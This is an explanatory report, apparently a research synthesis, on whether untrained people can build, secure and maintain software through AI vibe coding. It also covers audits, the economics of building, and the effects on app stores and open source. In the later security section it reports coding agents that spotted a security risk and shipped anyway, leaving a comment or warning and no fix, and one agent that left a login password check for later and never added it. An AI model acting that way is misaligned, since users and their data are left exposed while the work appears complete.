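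## Can people without training finish and maintain what they build?

People with no training can now turn an idea into a running program in minutes and put it online a few minutes later. They find it much harder to tell whether the program does what they wanted and whether strangers can read its data, and many get stuck when it breaks.

### A school-trips app

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes an app for managing school trips in Romania. Cristina Mancas teaches children aged 6 to 11 in Bucharest and has no background in software development. Her co-author, Christian Mancas, a database specialist at a university, used to build her apps, but she wanted to build this one herself.

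She wrote a long description in Romanian of the schools, classes, pupils and trips the app had to keep track of. She included rules, such as a class having between 10 and 27 pupils, and asked for a list of pupils who still hadn't paid the day before a trip. In about seven minutes, Google AI Studio produced a web app with menus in excellent Romanian and plausible sample data. Publishing it took about three minutes.

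The two of them spent more than 24 hours testing the app. In one table of trip totals, the headings were one column too far to the left. When they changed a child's date of birth, the app didn't update the child's age. It also let them schedule a class trip in the year 1. The app's calendar blocked birth dates that broke the age rules, but users could still type those dates in.

The woman in this case can't program, but she got a fairly complicated app that mostly worked, and she did all the testing of how it behaved in use. That shows it's possible, but one case can't show how often other people would manage the same, and she had several advantages over most of them. She was a skilled user of database apps and had just finished an online course in which she made more than 20 things with Google's AI. Christian Mancas also added four technical requirements to her description to prevent serious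 bugs, and he checked the database design. The paper's claim that "almost anybody" can vibe code successfully therefore goes well beyond its evidence.

The account also ends with the authors still collecting bugs to send back to AI Studio, so we don't know whether it could fix them or whether any school went on to use the app.

### Who gets a good first version

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), a laboratory study, gives a better idea of which skills help. In the study, 100 university students in Zurich each completed three vibe coding tasks on a platform the researchers built. It looked like Lovable or Replit, with a chat on the left and the running app on the right, but hid the code. It used Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025.

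The students explored a finished app and then had to get the model to copy it or add features. They got no written specification, because they could have pasted one into the chat. Two of the tasks involved everyday programs, such as a meal planner. The third used an app with deliberately meaningless labels, so that the model couldn't guess what it was for. A grader scored each feature without knowing whose work it was.

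Every student also took a 12-question computer science test that didn't depend on any one programming language, took a reasoning test, and wrote an essay explaining a technical concept to a non-expert.

| Measure | Correlation with vibe coding score | After adjusting for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science test | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Reasoning test | 0.35 | Not applicable |
| Essay | 0.29 | 0.19, not statistically significant |

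These effects are moderate. The average vibe coding score was 0.45 out of 1, and a student who did one standard deviation better than average on the computer science test would be expected to score about 0.52. Computer science and writing together accounted for 21% of the variation in vibe coding scores, so most of it had other causes.

Surprisingly, computer science still helped even though nobody could see the code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that training may teach people to break a problem into parts, or give them the vocabulary to describe what they want. An expert's ratings of prompt quality correlated more strongly with the students' scores (0.48) than any of the tests did. The students who used chatbots most often did somewhat worse, though this may be because weaker writers rely on them more.

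To take part, students had to have completed an introductory computer science course, used a chatbot for programming before and have advanced English, so the results don't show how people with no training would do. The gap between people who know some computer science and people who know none could easily be larger than any gap among the students. On the other hand, the results may understate what students like these can do, because the time limits were strict, several students ran out of time when they had nearly finished, and the model is now old.

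In *Can you feel the vibes?*, Gama, Calegario and colleagues (2025) studied a one-day hackathon they ran at a Brazilian public university. The 31 undergraduates, some of them beginners, included students of film, design and literature as well as computing. They formed nine teams, had about five hours to build software, and asked the mentors for no technical help. Teams produced working demonstrations, including a map of safe places for LGBT people and a recruitment site for neurodivergent job seekers.

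The code was uneven and needed rework, and teams tended to settle on an idea too early. The organisers had no plans for the projects to continue afterwards. Only four of the teams mixed computing students with others, and their results don't show what the film or design students could have done alone. The hackathon is good evidence that beginners can contribute to a demo in an afternoon, but it doesn't show whether they can maintain software, because a demo only has to work while someone is presenting it.

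### Testing

Vibe coders judge a program by how it behaves, so they can miss any fault that doesn't show up while they are trying it out. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) looked for such faults in four kinds of app built with Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable. The researchers asked each system to build the app, then add a feature, then reorganise the app, and finally change a feature. They found 23 distinct failures, and every system had at least one.

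Some faults were obvious, such as a picture gallery where clicking on one image opened another. Others took longer to appear. For a scheduling app, the researchers had specified that a speaker could fill only one slot. When they later allowed several speakers in the same slot, all three systems dropped the one-slot limit. All three also saved a user's favourite pictures by their position in the gallery, so different pictures could be marked as favourites after the page reloaded.

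The requests followed a script and nobody asked for repairs, so the study doesn't show how often a real user would end up with a broken app. But it does show that a quick test can mislead, because a new request can break a feature that used to work, and the maker has to think to test that feature again.

AI could help by checking apps for faults. Vir and colleagues planted 30 faults in four apps and asked three models to find them. The best, Claude, found 26. The researchers' own tool, FlowCheck, found all 30, but they had planted the kind of fault it can detect. It could have fully checked for only about half of the 23 failures that arose naturally.

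A more basic difficulty with automatic testing is that a test needs a definition of the right result, which software engineers call the oracle problem. In one of Vir and colleagues' examples, a shop's customer enters a valid discount code and sees "Discount applied!", but the total stays the same. If an AI writes its tests by reading the shop's source code, it may test only that the message appears, and the shop will pass. Somebody has to specify that the total should go down. A good model could surely infer that here, but not whether the owner wanted the discount to cover sale items.

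### Going online and keeping data private

Cristina Mancas published an app in about three minutes, while the same step nearly made Karpathy give up on MenuGen. Hosting is largely no longer an obstacle for simple apps, but this means people can now publish them before learning anything about protecting them.

The largest audit so far found security flaws in almost every app it tested. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source apps made with Claude Code or Lovable, each with at least 90% of its code written by AI. They randomly picked 200 of the apps that had a live website. AI tools searched the code for weaknesses, and a weakness counted only if two of the researchers agreed that it was exploitable.

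The researchers confirmed 1,186 flaws, and 91% of the apps had at least one. Among the apps with flaws, the median was six. They rated about two-thirds of the flaws high or critical severity. The most common flaw was a failure to check whether a user was allowed to see or change something.

More than half of the flaws broke a security rule that nobody had mentioned in the request, such as scrambling passwords before storing them. An app that stores passwords as plain text looks and works like one that doesn't, so a vibe coder gets no warning. One live app had a login page that never checked the password, because the agent had left a note to add the check later and hadn't added it.

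Deng and colleagues didn't measure the makers' skill, and many professionals use Claude Code, so the 91% isn't a figure for novices. We also can't tell how much of the problem is due to AI, because they didn't audit a matching set of apps written by people. Successive generations of models probably wrote the apps, so the figure doesn't describe any one generation.

Reports of exposed data bear more closely on people without training. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the Israeli security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive company data. PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, which summarises WIRED's report on the same research, contradicts Axios on what the 5,000 were. It says that more than 5,000 apps had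 essentially no access controls and that close to 2,000 of those seemed to expose private data.

The companies disputed the findings. Lovable and Base44 said Red Access hadn't given them the web addresses they needed to check the claims, and Replit's chief executive said anyone can make an app private with one click. But Axios confirmed several exposures, including a health company's list of clinical trials and a bank's internal finances. On some of the services, apps were public unless the user changed a setting, and people without training may not know the setting exists.

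The harm a mistake can do varies greatly. Red Access found a hospital app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. It also found an app for planning a couple's holiday in Belgium, with their hotel and dinner bookings, but the couple may never have noticed the mistake or cared about it.

### When something breaks

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who vibe code, with 54 each from non-developers, novice developers and professionals. The three groups had similar opinions of the code. They found it useful for prototypes but often flawed, and knew it could look right and still go wrong.

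Non-developers were more likely than either of the other groups to say they sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the AI's code. They were also more likely than professionals to respond to an error by asking the AI again without looking for the cause. About 45% of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and non-developers were the only group in which anyone said they never check it.

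The differences were fairly small, with experience accounting for no more than 7% of the variation in either answer about debugging. They seem to come from practice rather than job titles. People who wrote more code without AI checked more and asked the AI again less often, and once the researchers allowed for such habits, people's group no longer mattered. Just over half of the "non-developers" did some coding without AI, so that group wasn't all beginners. The survey also couldn't reach people who had got stuck and given up vibe coding.

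Hardly any other research compares trained and untrained people directly. In the review by Siddeeq and colleagues, 112 of the 144 sources that discussed users were about novices or non-programmers. But the review recorded only each source's intended audience, so it has no findings on how novices differ from experts. *Vibe Coding for Visualization Implementation* (2026) did compare the two groups, but it had only eight people in each, and "novice" meant new to one charting library. All 16 had vibe coded before, and all had or were studying for a postgraduate degree.

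There is even less evidence about maintenance. A review by Siddeeq and colleagues counted 267 reports of short-term results and only 62 of long-term ones. Of the 19 more reliable studies that reported on maintenance, 15 found that vibe coding made software harder to maintain and two found that it made it easier. That is a bad sign, but the review doesn't separate software built by amateurs from software built by professionals.

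In 68% of the projects in Deng and colleagues' collection, no more than 30 days separated the first change from the last. Someone would have to ask the makers whether each app was finished and working well, abandoned, or only a few weeks old when the researchers found it.

### Which obstacles fall as models improve

Deng and colleagues also tested whether better models would avoid the flaws they had found. For 70 of the flaws, they restored the project to the point just before the flaw appeared, asked an agent to build the same feature, and checked whether it made the same mistake. They tried eight set-ups, three times each, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which come in weaker (Luna), middle (Terra) and stronger (Sol) versions.

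| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Luna, short request | 39.5% |
| Terra, short request | 25.7% |
| Sol, short request | 26.2% |
| Terra, with a request for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Terra, with a request to review its own changes | 23.8% |
| Terra, with a request for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Terra, with a ready-made set of security instructions | 11.9% |
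| Terra, with a detailed technical request | 45.7% |

Moving from the weakest model to the middle one helped a good deal, but moving from the middle one to the strongest didn't help further. The comparison covers only three models from one family, so it can't show that progress has stopped, and later models may well do better.

The effect of wording is more encouraging for novices. Asking for code that was "ready for production", which anyone can do, cut the mistakes by more than half. The detailed technical request sounds like an expert's, but it made the results much worse, apparently because the agent followed it exactly and used less judgement of its own.

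As a rough calculation, suppose an app has six places where a flaw could arise independently. If the chance of a flaw at each place falls from 25.7% to 11.0%, the chance of at least one flaw in the app falls from 83% to 50%. That is a large improvement, but 50% is still too high for hospital software.

In about a fifth of the runs where a flaw came back, the agent had identified the risk and gone ahead anyway, often leaving a warning or a comment instead of a fix. App builders could deal with much of this themselves by adding the security instructions to every request and refusing to publish an app until the agent has fixed what it found. Some have started to do this. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes a Lovable scan that looks for security problems and can fix them automatically.

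These checks don't always work. Siddeeq and colleagues found 38 evaluations of safeguards such as automatic tests and human review. Sixteen reported a benefit, eight had mixed results, four found that the safeguard had failed or left the problem in place, and the rest gave no separate result.

The obstacles that come from not knowing how to program are shrinking at different speeds. It is already easy to write a simple app and put it online. Standard security should become easier, since the rules are much the same for every app and a company can apply them for the user. Repair is the hardest to predict, because good coding agents haven't existed long enough for anyone to see whether an untrained person can use them to keep an app running for several years.

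### What is left when AI does all the coding

Westenberg's "conceptualisation barrier" would remain even if AI were a perfect programmer. Cristina Mancas could describe her app because she organises school trips. She and her co-author didn't state the rule that a class can go on a trip only while the class exists, because it seemed too obvious, and the app let them move a 2025 class's trip to 2030. A better model would probably infer that rule, but it couldn't infer whether a child whose parents haven't paid may still get on the bus, because schools differ and somebody at the school has to decide.

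Some checks on a program's output require knowledge of the job, and training in computer science doesn't help with them. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) suggests a program that would turn several prescriptions into a personal timetable for a patient recovering from surgery. The program is too specialised to interest most software companies, but a doctor can check such a timetable better than most programmers could.

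But the same authors, who build such tools themselves, think a grounding in the basics of coding is perhaps the most essential requirement. They warn that beginners can feel confident in a program while it fills up with technical debt, meaning shortcuts and muddled code that make every later change harder. This advice comes from experience, not measurement, and some of it may date quickly because agents can already do two of the things the authors want clinicians to learn, saving old versions and writing documentation, though agents can't tell a doctor whether a dose is right for her patient.

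Someone also has to take responsibility for the program when it fails. Ong and colleagues suggest that the precautions should depend on who relies on it. For a personal tool that uses no patient data and doesn't affect clinical decisions, they think the maker's own testing and judgement are the main safeguard. If a whole department uses a tool, such as a scheduler, a second person should review its logic, a named person should be responsible for maintaining it, and the IT team should know it exists. They advise against using vibe coding alone for anything that could harm a patient if it failed.

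Deng and colleagues see a mismatch because the agent does most of the design and coding while the user remains responsible for security and upkeep. An untrained user is poorly equipped to handle these tasks. A company that sells app builders could accept some of that responsibility, but it would have to charge for it and would probably limit what people could build.

Fried's objection about upkeep applies to a clinic's vibe coded scheduler, because someone has to fix it promptly when it breaks, but hardly to a family's chore chart. People without training are much more likely to keep using what they build if nobody else depends on it.

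## Where does the comparison between media and software hold, and where does it fail?

An amateur with a phone can make both a family's chore chart app and its holiday photos, but people make them for different reasons and face different problems afterwards. How many people will build software depends partly on motive, the need for an audience, effort, upkeep, the harm a failure can do and competition from ready-made products. Most of these factors make people less likely to build software than to post media.

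### Why posting comes more easily

People are less likely to start building software than to start posting. Everyday events such as a child's birthday give them something to post, and friends react within minutes, which encourages another post. People make software mostly to get something done, and many never notice that a program could do it. Those who do start building have a better reason to continue than those who post, because a useful program helps its maker every week, while friends soon forget even a popular post.

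Software has a clear advantage over media because it doesn't need an audience. Most posts lose their point if nobody sees them, but a program that sorts one person's receipts works just as well with no followers.

Building still takes more effort than posting, although Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the app builder Wabi, thinks software is a little easier to make than content. She argues in Platformer's *This founder isn't hiring junior engineers anymore* that good looks and money help people make videos, while an app depends only on the quality of the idea. That may be true for people who want to impress strangers, but most posts are snapshots, which nearly always work. Casey Newton, who was interviewing her, had made an app with Wabi that day, and the phone's keyboard covered the button he needed to press. He asked Wabi to fix this, but the button stayed covered. Kuyda said Wabi's score on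 its own quality tests had risen from between 10% and 15% to over 80% in about a year, and she expected nearly 90% after a change of technology. If that means one app in ten would still have something wrong with it, the faults could discourage many people from making apps, just as a camera that spoiled one picture in ten would discourage many from taking photos.

A photo needs no maintenance, but a program can stop working when the phone's operating system changes or an online service it relies on closes. This makes people less likely to build software and to keep what they've built.

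Someone who writes a bad post may lose a friend or a job, but a bad program can lose or expose other people's data without its maker finding out. In principle this risk should also deter people from building software. It probably deters few beginners, since many don't know it exists, and has more effect on whether anyone else will use what they make. Kuyda's example is an AI therapy app made by a friend, who could read your sessions, leave them where anyone can find them, or lose them by forgetting to maintain the app.

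The biggest difference is probably that home-made software competes with ready-made products. A company's budgeting app can easily replace a home-made one, but no stock photograph can replace a parent's picture of their own child. People are therefore much less likely to make software than to post media, unless their needs are unusual.

Kuyda expects people to replace calorie counters, fitness trackers and meditation apps with their own versions, and she points out that customers soon abandon the ones they pay for. This abandonment is weak support for her forecast. If people stop opening a meditation app because they have stopped meditating, they are unlikely to keep using one they made themselves.

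### When building saves time

A simple model shows how effort, upkeep and ready-made products interact. Building pays when

time saved > time to build + upkeep

This is a version of von Hippel and Baldwin's inequality that measures value only in hours. Suppose a program would save its maker 5 minutes a week (4.3 hours a year) and would need 2 hours of upkeep a year unless AI does the upkeep.

| Option | Time saved in the first year | Time spent | Net result |
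|---|---|---|---|
| Build it in 20 hours | 4.3 hours | 22 hours | Lose 17.7 hours |
| Build it in 1 hour | 4.3 hours | 3 hours | Gain 1.3 hours |
| Use a free app that saves 4 of the 5 minutes | 3.5 hours | None | Gain 3.5 hours |
| Build it in 1 hour, and AI does the upkeep | 4.3 hours | 1 hour | Gain 3.3 hours |
| AI notices the problem, builds the program and does the upkeep, and the user spends 6 minutes approving it | 4.3 hours | 0.1 hours | Gain 4.2 hours |

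The 20-hour program would need more than eight years to save its maker the time spent on it. Cutting the build to an hour turns a large loss into a small gain, but the free app still saves more time, including in later years. The home-made program's better fit saves one extra minute a week, or 52 minutes a year, while its upkeep takes two hours a year.

Upkeep therefore matters more than building once building is quick. If AI does the upkeep, the home-made program is only 8 minutes behind the free app in the first year and moves ahead of it in the second.

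The size of the problem matters too. If a program takes an hour to build and two hours to maintain, and there is no alternative, it has to save at least three and a half minutes a week to be worth making in the first year. If a free app already does 80% of the job, the program has to save more than 17 minutes a week to beat the app in that year. Most people have some chores that large, but fewer that no company has tried to solve.

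Some of these assumptions overstate the benefit of building. Moore finishes only about half the projects she starts. If each attempt takes an hour and half of them fail, each working program takes two hours, and the gain from the one-hour build falls from 80 minutes to 20. Other assumptions understate the benefit, because the free app takes time to find and set up and may come with advertisements. Sharing the program can also change the answer. If it saves 30 colleagues 5 minutes each a week, together they save 130 hours a year, and even the 20-hour build recovers the time spent on it in about two months.

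Every row except the last assumes that somebody has noticed the problem. Someone who never notices it gains nothing from easier building, so AI that finds problems could change the number of programs in use more than AI that writes better code. It would also suggest tools that nobody wants. If it made ten bad suggestions for each good one, and each took a minute to dismiss, the user would lose only ten minutes per good suggestion, but many people would still switch the suggestions off.

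The model leaves out every reason to build except saving time, and people who make software for themselves often care more about something else.

### From situated software to home-cooked apps

In *Situated Software* (2004), written a year after his essay on blogs, Clay Shirky described software that his students at New York University were making for one another. He used the term for software made for a particular social group, often of a few dozen people. One example, from 2002, was Teachers on the Run, where students commented anonymously on their professors and voted on one another's comments. Their academic programme had only about 200 students, but the site collected over a thousand votes in a day.

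RateMyProfessors.com, a public website, had done the same job for years with many more features, but nobody on the programme had bothered to use it. The students knew who had made Teachers on the Run, and it listed only their own professors. A close fit was evidently worth far more to them than the one minute in five that the model allows.

Software for a small group can also be simpler. Another student project, WeBe, organised group purchases of things like computer chips. A public website would have needed advance payments or a rating system to deal with people who didn't pay. WeBe only had to show clearly who owed money, because its users all knew each other and didn't want to be embarrassed.

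Shirky also acknowledged that such programs seldom work anywhere else, may fail if the group grows, tend not to last, and leave their makers providing support to everyone who uses them. He still expected the number of people who write code to go "way up, by 2015". But his students were poor evidence for a forecast about the public, because about half were technologists, the rest were artists comfortable with computers, and his course required them to build something.

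The writer Robin Sloan applied the idea to a single family. *An app can be a home-cooked meal* (Sloan, 2020) quotes Shirky and describes BoopSnoop, an app that four relatives use to send each other photos and videos. They had used Tapstack, a commercial app, until it shut down in 2019. Sloan built the replacement in about a week and spent roughly half of that time on Apple's procedures for approving code to run on a phone.

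Sloan wanted BoopSnoop to stay free of advertisements and to change only when the family wanted it to. In *Five years of home-cooked apps*, Sloan (2025) calls this "sovereignty" and considers it the most important property of software he makes himself. The app saved nobody any time, and it didn't save money either, because Instagram and WhatsApp were free.

His yearly notes are also a rare record of upkeep. In February 2025 he reported changing "literally nothing", yet the app had gone from build 26 to build 30 in twelve months. His family gets the app through Apple's testing service, where each build expires after 90 days, so he had probably uploaded the same program four times to keep it running. He had to remember to do this, although the uploads would have taken far less than two hours in total.

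Sloan compares himself to a home cook, who learns to cook without intending to become a chef. The comparison explains well why an amateur might enjoy programming. It is weaker evidence of how many will, because people have to eat every day but rarely need a new app. Sloan had also been writing code for most of his life.

AI has removed much of that last requirement, and the advocates of 2026 expect the habit to spread well beyond people like him. In *Hyper-Personalized Software Is Now Accessible to Everyone*, the blogger Little Miss Data describes inviting other mothers to vibe code on her patio one evening. They worked in healthcare, marketing, education and finance, and each had a working prototype by the end of the night. Zhuo (2026), in *How to Stop Complaining About Your Software*, observes that billionaires and interns have been using much the same software, and thinks this is about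 to end. Thomas Paul Mann, whose company makes the Mac app builder Glaze, expects that within a few years people will have made half the software they use, according to Platformer's *The case for making your own apps*.

The patio evening shows that people outside the software business can finish something when a friend arranges the occasion. It matters more whether they were still using it a month later, and there is evidence on both sides. Kuyda says people forgive faults in an app when it is theirs, and she is proud of her own imperfect weightlifting tracker. Newton felt that pride too, but Platformer reports that he used some of his earlier tools only occasionally and that their lack of polish began to bother him.

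### When an assistant writes the program

Someone uploads a year of bank statements to a chatbot and asks how much they spent on food. The chatbot writes a short program to add up the food purchases, runs it and replies with a total, and the user may never learn that there was a program.

An assistant can also produce something for people to click on without being asked. Wabi now puts an AI assistant in a group chat. *AI进不了相亲相爱一家人，怎么办？* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese article, describes it producing a restaurant poll when people discuss where to eat, an itinerary with a map and a budget when they plan a New Year trip, and a tracker when they talk about getting fit.

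Whether these people are creators depends on the definition.

| What the person does | Prompted new code | Asked for a program | Decided how a program should behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what they spent on food | Yes | No | No |
| Adds a restaurant to a poll the assistant made | No | No | No |
| Has the poll changed so that everyone gets two votes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asks for an exercise tracker and tries it out | Yes | Yes | Yes |

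The first definition is too loose. Half of American adults use AI every week, and under it most of them could become "software creators" without meaning to make anything or knowing that they had. Requiring people to ask for a program is too strict, because it excludes people who modify an existing tool, whom von Hippel's surveys would count.

Deciding how a program should behave is the best test. It separates writing a formula from typing numbers into a colleague's spreadsheet. The person with the bank statements could pass it too. If they tell the assistant to produce the same total every month and leave out any shopping they did for their mother, they have set a rule for data that doesn't exist yet, even if they think of it as just giving instructions.

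By this test, better assistants could reduce the number of creators. The largest gain in the time-saving table is in the last row, where the user makes nothing. Kuyda has said that people want software suited to their needs without spending time building it, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* (2026).

Posting has no close equivalent to software that an assistant makes unasked. Friends might welcome a poll made this way, but few people would want an assistant to post holiday news in their name, because the point of such a post is that it comes from them.

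### Attention, Apple and Wabi

People who want strangers to use their apps face the same shortage of attention that bloggers did. Burkhardt (2026), in *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*, repeats a figure from Apple's June developer conference that people were submitting over 1,000 apps an hour. Sensor Tower's estimate for the first half of the year works out at about 130 new apps an hour, so most of those submissions must have been updates or apps that never appeared. Even 130 an hour is far more than anyone could look at, and Mehrotra (2026), in *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple’s App Store*, notes that downloads haven't kept pace. Getting people to try an unknown app is also harder than getting them to watch an unknown video, because the video starts playing on its own, while they have to choose to install the app and perhaps hand over their data.

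Apple also has more control over what software can run on an iPhone than any company has over photographs. It reviews each app before release. Its Guideline 2.5.2 forbids apps from downloading or running code that changes what they or other apps do, but an app builder on a phone is designed to do roughly that.

MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Apple was blocking updates to two such builders, Replit and Vibecode. Apple said it had no rule against vibe coding and was applying its existing guidelines. People familiar with the talks said Apple was close to approving both apps if they made changes. Replit would have to show users their new apps in a separate browser rather than inside Replit, and Vibecode would have to stop making software for Apple devices. Apple exempts some educational apps, but only if users can see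 and edit all the code, which is of little use to people who don't read it.

Apple went further with other companies. *Apple Blocks Vibe Coding Apps on the App Store* reports that Apple removed one builder, Anything, restored it in early April and removed it again within a day. TBPN Digest's *Apple blocks vibe-coding apps from App Store* (2026) reports that a startup valued at $100 million tried to comply by running its users' apps as web pages inside its own app, and that Apple rejected this too.

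The rule has a reasonable purpose, because Apple can't vouch for code written after its review. But Apple also sells developers access to its customers and makes a rival programming tool, so it has its own reasons to dislike apps that make apps. Tsai, in *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*, asks why, if the rule is old, Apple blocked the updates but hadn't rejected the apps in the first place. Anyone can still build a web app in a browser, so Apple hasn't prevented people from making software on a phone, but it has made the process more awkward than sharing photos on Instagram, which never had to send users to another app to see the picture they had just taken.

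Wabi tried to solve the problems of attention and trust together. Mehta and Bellan report in *Replika founder raises $20M pre-seed for Wabi, the ‘YouTube of apps’* (2025) that Eugenia Kuyda, who launched Wabi, described it as YouTube for apps. The mini apps people made with it existed only inside Wabi, so their makers did not have to go through the App Store (TBPN Digest, *Replika founder Eugenia Kuyda launches Wabi*, 2025).

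Kuyda thinks people will share personal software only if one platform stores everyone's data and takes responsibility for security and maintenance. Such a platform would address both the worry about a friend's therapy app and Fried's objection that a home-made program is one more thing to look after. But its users would give up the sovereignty that Sloan values. Kuyda promises that apps on Wabi "will never go away", but that depends on Wabi surviving, and Sloan built BoopSnoop because Tapstack didn't survive.

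When Wabi opened to the public on October 19, 2026, it was an assistant for group chats that can make small tools as people talk. EconoTimes reports that the service was free and that Wabi hadn't settled on a business model. Ten days later, Wabi (2026) announced that it had raised $55 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and described itself as a personal AI assistant "built for life together". Wabi had planned to be YouTube for apps, but it now leads with private groups. Photo sharing also moved from public feeds to group chats, and small tools suit families and friends better than a feed of strangers. The valuation shows that investors expect a large business, but it doesn't show that many people will make apps.

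### How more building could mean less shared software

The camera view in Sloan's app was an open-source component, code that strangers had published for anyone to use and change. He doubted the project would have been possible without it, and he knew he ought to publish his own code in return.

AI agents build on the same stock of free parts, usually called packages. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model to examine what happens to that stock when agents choose the packages. The people who maintain packages often earn nothing from them directly, but they benefit when users read the documentation, discover a paid version, hire them as consultants or spread their name. A vibe coder may not know which packages an app contains, in which case none of this happens.

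In the model, a developer pays to build a package before knowing how good it will be. Once the quality is clear, the developer releases it only if the expected rewards from users cover the cost of documenting and maintaining it. Users then pick a package and either work with it directly or have an AI do so. AI encourages developers by making packages easier to use and new ones cheaper to build, but it also reduces the reward developers get from each user.

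The economists consider a case where 70% of use goes through AI. Building a new package becomes about 12% cheaper, but the average reward per user falls by 70%, because the maintainer is rewarded only by the other 30% of users. Developers would start as many projects as before only if the reward fell by no more than about 11%.

The number of packages that developers share follows a simple rule in the model:

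packages shared ∝ reward per user ÷ cost of sharing

If the reward falls by 70% and the cost of sharing stays the same, the number of shared packages also falls by 70%. Under the economists' formulas and preferred values, users end up about 36% worse off, even after counting the benefit of better AI.

The result is different if only professional developers use AI and everyone else still deals with packages directly. By the same formulas, developers then start about 16% more projects, but the number they share does not rise, because extra competition raises the quality a package needs to be worth releasing.

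Some evidence suggests that software can gain users while its maker earns less from it. Tailwind CSS, a popular package for designing web pages, has become more widely used, but its creator reported in 2026 that visits to its documentation were down about 40% since early 2023 and revenue was down nearly 80%. This is only one project, and a fall in revenue can have several causes.

The alarming numbers depend heavily on the assumption that AI-mediated users bring maintainers nothing. Koren and colleagues also consider cases where maintainers have other income, such as grants or contracts with large companies. If 70% of use went through AI, the number of new projects would hold up only if about 84% of maintainers' income came from such sources, or if each AI-mediated user brought in about 84% as much as a direct user. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share subscription revenue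 with maintainers according to how often agents use each package, much as Spotify pays musicians.

The model also keeps the cost of sharing fixed, which may be its weakest assumption. AI may reduce that cost by writing documentation and helping with bug reports. By the rule above, if the cost of sharing also fell by 70%, developers would share as many packages as before. But AI may also increase it. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, says about 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were worthless AI output that volunteers still had to read.

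The model also leaves out people who share for pleasure, and agents that write a component from scratch because that is easier than finding one. Several of its values come from other research. For example, the economists estimate how readily users switch between packages from a study of video games sold between 1994 and 2002. Their result is better read as a warning that the stock of shared code could shrink while more people build than as a forecast of how much it will shrink.

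In *The age of personalized software*, the developer Sam Saffron (2025) describes another way this could happen. He uses AI to make custom versions of open-source programs and keeps the changes private, because he doesn't want to ask anyone to review code that he vibe coded for himself. He calls this an accidental "anti open-source" practice. Each private version may suit its maker perfectly, but nobody else gets the improvement.
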